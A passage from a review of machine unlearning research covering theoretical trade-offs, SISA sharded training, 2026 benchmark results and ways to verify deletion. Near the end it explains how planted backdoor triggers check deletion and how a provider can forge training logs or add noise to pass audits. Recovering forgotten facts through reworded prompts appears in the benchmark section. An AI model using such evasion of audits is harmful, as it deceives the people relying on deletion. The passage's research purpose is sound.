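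One objection is that retraining also depends on the order of the data, so models with different histories may need different targets. If the forget set is a few records from dataset A, retraining on the rest of A and then B gives a different model from retraining in the reverse order, so two unlearned models could differ and both be correct. This doesn't apply to the experiments. Removing the refusals leaves the same three datasets in the same order in every version, so a single target is fair. The objection weakens the theorem but doesn't refute it, because the distance between two retrained models is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned ones keeps growing.

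A better objection is that Yu and colleagues never measured how far any language model was from a retrained one, and they compared models after equal amounts of unlearning. A developer could instead stop unlearning in each model when it reached a chosen forget score. That might narrow the differences between models, but another of Yu and colleagues' experiments suggests it wouldn't remove them. They taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answers in six orders, then unlearned one wording. The other wording also became unlikely in only two of the six orders.

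Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the training history and matching the retrained model. Their result does not cover certified removal, SISA or other methods that use retained data, change the original training or rely on certified procedures with more access to the model or data.

### When the retained data resembles the forgotten data

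A conflict between forgetting and accuracy seems likely when the two sets of data are similar. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when a single small update can raise the loss on the forget set by a required amount without also raising it on the retain set. Their measure of hardness is the dot product of the two gradients, $h = g_r \cdot g_f$, which is large when the same changes to the parameters help with both sets. If $Q$ is the required rise and $R$ is the largest permitted step, harm to the retain set is unavoidable when

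$$h > \lVert g_r\rVert\sqrt{\lVert g_f\rVert^2 - Q^2/R^2}$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1, the largest allowed step is 0.1, and the required rise is 0.06. The hardness threshold is then 0.8. At a hardness of 0.5, the best update meets the requirement and still lowers the retain loss by about 0.039. At 0.9, any update that meets the requirement raises the retain loss by at least 0.019. The calculation works for deep networks because it approximates the loss as linear over one small step, so it can't be used to predict the effect of many steps.

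If the goal is to match the retrained model, unlearning is easiest when the forget and retain sets are identical. Retraining on an identical copy of the deleted data would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so there is nothing to remove. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) includes a theorem that the problem is simple when the unlearned model still predicts the removed data well. Guo and colleagues similarly found that typical handwritten digits were easy to remove and oddly shaped ones were hard. Chen and colleagues treat identical sets as the hardest case, since any harm to one is harm to the other, but the conflict they have shown is between accuracy and suppression, and it doesn't carry over to completeness.

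The same distinction matters for image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, study requests to erase a concept, such as horses, while keeping related ones, such as donkeys. They represent each concept as a region of the model's internal activity and define entanglement, κ, as the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts. If $p$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, the average disturbance to other concepts, γ, satisfies

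$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-p)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the model's output can change as its internal activity changes. Their estimates of κ for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 were 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. With $p = 0.05$, the minimum disturbance is about 0.26/L for castles and 0.85/L for dogs, or 3.3 times as much. The measured disturbance from STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, was 75.9 for castles and 257.0 for dogs, a ratio of 3.4.

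None of the thirteen methods that Wang and colleagues tested scored both above 90 out of 100 for erasing the target and above 80 for preserving its neighbours. STEREO scored 99.8 for erasure but 18.0 for preservation. The most balanced method, TRUST, scored 94.2 and 76.4.

The bound applies to any erasure method, but its assumptions are substantial. Wang and colleagues assume that erasure must shift activity throughout the target's region by some minimum amount, which they checked on six methods. They also need a regularity condition, because the share of the "dog" region that overlaps with other concepts may differ from the share of other prompts that fall inside it. Some of the entanglement is also a matter of definition, because the neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and "dog" hasn't been erased from a model that can still draw labradors.

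Wang and colleagues measure damage against the original model. A model retrained without any pictures of horses might also draw donkeys worse. If so, completeness requires some of this damage.

### Which conflicts depend on their assumptions

The conflict over suppression is the most general, because neither more computing nor better access to data would separate two concepts that overlap. It goes away only if the aim is to match the retrained model. The conflict Cohen and colleagues describe, between matching that model and protecting the people whose data remain, is just as hard to remove for a published median.

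The limits on speed and on local methods come from restricted access to data. For smooth, strongly convex problems, a provider that can use both the forget set and the retain set avoids these limits. For deep networks, nobody has proved whether such a provider can always unlearn quickly with a useful guarantee. None of these theorems involves verifiability.

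## How do methods perform when tested on several requirements at once?

SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training gives exact unlearning for deep networks by confining each record's influence to a small part of the model. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the trade-offs of this approach.

### Exact unlearning by dividing the data

Suppose a provider has 1,000 training records. It splits them into five shards of 200 and trains a separate model on each, so every record affects only one model. It cuts each shard into four slices of 50. Each model trains on its first slice, then on the first two together, and so on. The provider saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. The five models vote to classify a new item.

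Now someone asks the provider to delete a record in the third slice of the second shard. The provider loads the checkpoint from just before that slice, removes the record and repeats the last two stages of that model's training. The other four models don't change. This repeats two of the twenty training stages, and the resulting models follow the same distribution as five models trained from scratch without the record.

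Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each and trained one model per shard. On simple tasks, this made unlearning 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder photograph-labelling task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and the right label was among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. Accuracy fell further because each model saw only a twentieth of the data, which was too little for a hard task. Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other data, reduced this drop to about two points.

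Sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. Slicing always saves time but takes up storage. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a provider that keeps every checkpoint must store 1,000 sets of parameters.

SISA applies broadly, with some conditions. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), sharding works with any kind of model, including decision trees, but slicing needs a model that learns incrementally. Voting also assumes that the model outputs a label. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to models that estimate the answers to database queries, and had to add up the models' estimates instead of taking a vote. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the exact guarantee holds only if people choose their deletions without reacting to the model's earlier outputs. By choosing the shards independently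 of one another, that paper extends a guarantee to requests that do react to those outputs.

A provider using SISA fixes the balance between speed, accuracy and storage before training. Liu, Dou and colleagues tried to make the balance adjustable afterwards in *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2024). Their framework lets the operator control which data the model trains on during unlearning, how much noise to add and how closely to follow a separate "proxy" model. In their experiments, these controls shifted the balance between privacy, accuracy and running time. They don't remove the trade-off, and they don't cover storage or verifiability.

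### Three tests from 2026

In *Machine Unlearning: A Perspective, Taxonomy, and Benchmark Evaluation*, Cosentino, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared SISA with retraining and four methods that need less computation. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters, to sort news stories into four topics, then removed about 30,000 training items spread evenly over the topics.

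The "ascent and descent" method alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and training on retained data. The influence method takes an approximate Newton step, like the one in certified removal. Distillation trains the model to copy a retrained model's predictions, and scrubbing moves the model's parameters towards those of the retrained model. The article's text and results table give different figures for three running times, so the table here lists both, with the text's figure first.

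| Method | Accuracy on deleted items | Accuracy on new items | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 93% | 710 |
| Retraining | 93.2% | 93.1% | 540 |
| Ascent and descent | 93.7% | 93.4% | 300 or 360 |
| Influence | 94.8% | 93.4% | 360 or 120 |
| Distillation | 94.1% | 93.1% | 395, plus 540 for retraining |
| Scrubbing | 93.8% | 93.1% | 380, plus 540 for retraining |
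| SISA | 83.7% | 83.6% | 980 or 620 |

The target for accuracy on deleted items is the retrained model's 93.2%. Ascent and descent came closest and was faster than retraining by either figure. The influence method barely changed accuracy on the deleted items. Distillation and scrubbing need a retrained model to copy, so in practice they would take longer than retraining alone. Cosentino and colleagues include them only to show the best such methods could do. These differences are small, and each method ran with a fixed random seed, so some differences may be due to chance.

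SISA was slower than retraining on either figure because the deletions affected every shard. It did better with a request to delete four items, which took 435 seconds. Preparing for deletions increased the initial training time from 710 seconds to 1,290 and required about 6.5 gigabytes of storage for the 24 checkpoints.

SISA is guaranteed to match a group of models retrained on the remaining shards, but Cosentino and colleagues compared it with a single retrained model. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of dividing the data with the effect of unlearning, so SISA's low accuracy doesn't mean that it forgot incompletely.

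Membership inference could not distinguish between the methods. Cosentino and colleagues measured the probability that the test ranks a random training item above a random unseen one, so a score of 0.5 is chance. The original model scored 0.512 before any unlearning, and the retrained model scored 0.505. SISA had the nominally best score, 0.500, but by far the worst accuracy.

Accuracy on the forget set can also miss information that remains in a model. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes from image classifiers. The earlier layers of such a classifier turn a picture into a list of features, and the final layer turns those features into a label. Gao and colleagues froze the earlier layers and trained a new final layer, called a linear probe, on all the data, including the deleted class. If the probe recognises that class, the features still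 distinguish it from the others.

One method Gao and colleagues tested trains the model on the deleted images with random labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut accuracy on one deleted class from 94% to zero, but the probe still reached 92.5%. In another experiment, they changed only the final layer, so the features were identical to the original model's. Most methods still cut accuracy on the deleted class to about zero and kept it high on the other classes, so they would have passed a test that checked only outputs.

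However, the probe also reached 77.4% on a retrained model that had never seen the deleted class. Features that help to tell cats from lorries also help to recognise dogs, and the probe itself is trained on the deleted class. Leftover information is therefore indicated by the 15-point gap between the two models rather than by the 92.5% alone. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe scored lower after random labelling (79.0%) than after retraining (85.2%).

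Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy that ties the final layer to the average features of each class. Combined with one existing method, it lowered the probe's accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%. The model's accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%, compared with 94.7% after retraining. They present this as better than retraining, and it may be for someone who wants to suppress a class. Judged by completeness, however, it overshoots, because the model's features are worse at separating the deleted class than those of a model that never saw it.

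Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, also find retraining inadequate. They built three image datasets and one question-and-answer dataset in which the deleted items had altered or paraphrased near-copies. Deleted items often still influenced the models through these near-copies, even after the image models were retrained from scratch. Xu and colleagues call this incomplete unlearning, but it is complete under Nguyen and colleagues' definition because the near-copies belong to the retain set. People whose photographs can still be recovered may well prefer Xu and colleagues' view.

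Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* whether language models still reveal forgotten facts indirectly. A model might no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. The researchers wrote indirect questions with six logical structures, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They applied six unlearning methods to three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and measured the percentage fall in accuracy. One method cut the Llama model's accuracy by 63.5% on questions that require following a chain of facts, but by 27.6% on those that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

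They then tried to recover the forgotten answers without supplying any new information, by sampling answers differently, changing the prompts or compressing the model. The results depended heavily on the approach. For one method on the largest model, two approaches recovered none of the forgotten answers to direct questions, and the third recovered 90.8%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the answers.

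No method combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and good reasoning. Qian and colleagues report that a method called PALU scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for resistance on the Llama model with the Wikidata facts, but kept only 49.9% of the model's reasoning ability. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on a topic, kept 99.2% but scored poorly for forgetting. PALU's forgetting score needs some caution because a separate table for the same model, with no dataset named, has no PALU score above 80.6%. The benchmark also has no retrained model to compare against, so it measures suppression rather than completeness.

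| Requirement | Cosentino and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Outputs, internal activity and parameters compared with a retrained model | Outputs and features compared with a retrained model | Not measured |
| Timeliness | Running time | Not measured | Not measured |
| Accuracy | Kept and new items | Kept classes | Reasoning ability |
| Lightweight cost | Checkpoint storage, for SISA only | Not measured | Not measured |
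| Provable guarantee | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Model-agnosticism | One model | Three kinds of image network | Three language models |
| Verifiability | Not measured from a user's position | Not measured | Not measured |
| Type of request | Individual items, mostly in one large batch | Whole classes | Facts and book content |

### Turning several results into one score

These three studies report their measures separately. Combining the measures into one score would require a formula, and the choice of formula can change which method ranks first. For example, PALU's reported scores are 93.0%, 87.1% and 49.9%. A hypothetical method that scored 75% on all three measures would rank below PALU on a simple average (75% to 76.7%). It would rank above PALU if the scores were multiplied (0.42 to 0.40), because one low score pulls down the whole product, or if only the worst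 score counted (75% to 49.9%).

Competition organisers have combined scores by both averaging and multiplying. The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, in 2023, multiplied a score for forgetting by the model's accuracy relative to a retrained model. The unlearning task at SemEval-2025, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions, averaged three scores. One combined results on the forget and retain sets, another came from membership inference, and the last was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

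An average like this can rank a ruined model above an untouched one. Suppose unlearning leaves a model that produces only gibberish. It scores 0 on the combined forget and retain measure, but 1 on membership inference, because it responds to training data and unseen data in the same way. Guessing among four options gives it about 0.25 on MMLU. Its average is 0.42, while an untouched model with scores of 0, 0 and 0.5 averages 0.17. The organisers therefore limited awards to models that kept at least 75% of their original MMLU accuracy.

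Both competitions limited running time but didn't score it, so a method gained nothing by finishing early. No established benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine forgetting, utility and efficiency into a single number. Cosentino and colleagues instead suggest separate pass marks for accuracy, behaviour on the deleted data and similarity to the retrained model. This prevents a good result on one measure from hiding a bad one on another, but someone still has to choose the pass marks.

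### Checking the finished model

The researchers in these studies had the training data and the original model, but someone who asks a company to delete their data usually has only that data and the ability to query the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* divides the available checks into behavioural ones, which examine how a model responds, and parametric ones, which examine its parameters or training records.

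A membership inference check requires the deleted items and the model's responses to them, preferably with confidence scores. Many versions also require training several comparison models, which few users could afford. A strong result is evidence that the data still influences the model, but a weak one proves little because an item may have been hard to detect from the start, as the DistilBERT test showed. A dishonest provider can also weaken the result by adding noise to the model's outputs or hiding its confidence scores.

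The backdoor check needs only ordinary queries, but the user must plant the trigger before training. Suppose a user's photographs carry a mark that causes a ten-class model to label them "ship". After the supposed deletion, the user submits 20 new photographs with the mark. A model that never learned the trigger should label about two of them "ship" if its predictions are spread evenly across the classes, so 19 "ship" labels would be strong evidence that the provider did nothing.

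If the model gives only two such answers, the user knows that the trigger has stopped working, but not whether the model has lost everything else it learned from the photographs. The provider could have removed only the trigger or blocked inputs that carry it. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* points out that ordinary later changes, such as further training or pruning (removing some of the parameters), can also disable a trigger. It proposes reconstructing training items from the model's parameters before and after unlearning. This needs no planted data and can cover many more items, but a trusted third party must have access to the parameters. In the paper's experiments, some methods based on further training seemed to increase the influence of the data they were supposed to remove.

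These checks can also contradict one another. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* cites work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model passed one check and failed another, so a provider could report only the check the model passed.

### Checking the procedure

Parametric checks can offer stronger guarantees, but they require more access. A certificate such as Guo and colleagues' bounds the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one, provided that its mathematical assumptions hold and the provider ran the certified method. An auditor needs the model's parameters and details of its training to confirm both conditions.

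An auditor can also replay the training. The provider keeps a log of the model's parameters at each step, the batch of data used and the update rule. For each step $t$, the auditor checks that

$$\lVert w_t - g_t(w_{t-1}, d_t)\rVert \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad d_t \cap D_f = \varnothing$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the logged parameters, $g_t$ is the update rule, $d_t$ is the batch and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The inequality confirms that the logged batch produces the logged parameters, and the other condition confirms that the batch contains no deleted data. The auditor needs the tolerance because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

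*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a provider can forge such a log. In the earlier example, the model consists of one number and learns from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A training step on the batch {1, 5} pulls the model towards their mean, 3. A step on {2, 4} pulls it towards 3 by exactly the same amount. If the owner of the 5 asks for its deletion, the provider can replace {1, 5} with {2, 4} in the log without changing the model, and every step will still pass the auditor's check.

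Thudi and colleagues found near-matches of this kind for standard neural networks and datasets, with errors as small as one in a million, according to *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. Zhang and colleagues later forged logs with less computation by replacing each deleted item with the most similar retained item of the same class. Their forged logs passed with a tolerance of one in a thousand, so a stricter auditor might catch some of them but would risk rejecting honest providers whose hardware differs.

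Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's parameters, because training with or without the deleted item can produce the same parameters. They argue that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that a provider can usefully prove only that it ran a suitable one.

A forged log shows only that training without the item could have produced the same model. That doesn't prove that no harm remains, because the provider picked the replacement batches by hand, and an honest run with random batches might almost never produce that model. The bound based on ε and δ avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of different outcomes over many possible runs. For the same reason, an auditor can't confirm the bound by inspecting one finished model.

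Researchers have responded in two main ways. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and replaces the comparison with a retrained model with a statistical test of independence on the model's outputs. The paper proves that a model that passes this test and stays useful enough satisfies a form of approximate unlearning. This makes the finished model easier to check, but the result is still only as reliable as the test data and the statistics.

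Other methods try to prove that the unlearning procedure was followed. Weng and colleagues run SISA inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which makes it harder for the provider to tamper with the training or its records. Eisenhofer and colleagues use short cryptographic proofs that a computation followed the rules, which an auditor can check without repeating the training. They also keep a chained record in which any later change is detectable. They tested their approach on linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* concludes that both approaches need too many resources for most large systems, and Weng and colleagues' approach mainly suits SISA.

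Even a perfect proof of this kind establishes only that the provider ran a particular procedure on particular data. If the procedure was SISA, the user gets exact unlearning, but if it was gradient ascent, much of the data's influence may remain. The proof also doesn't cover a copy of the old model that the provider keeps elsewhere.
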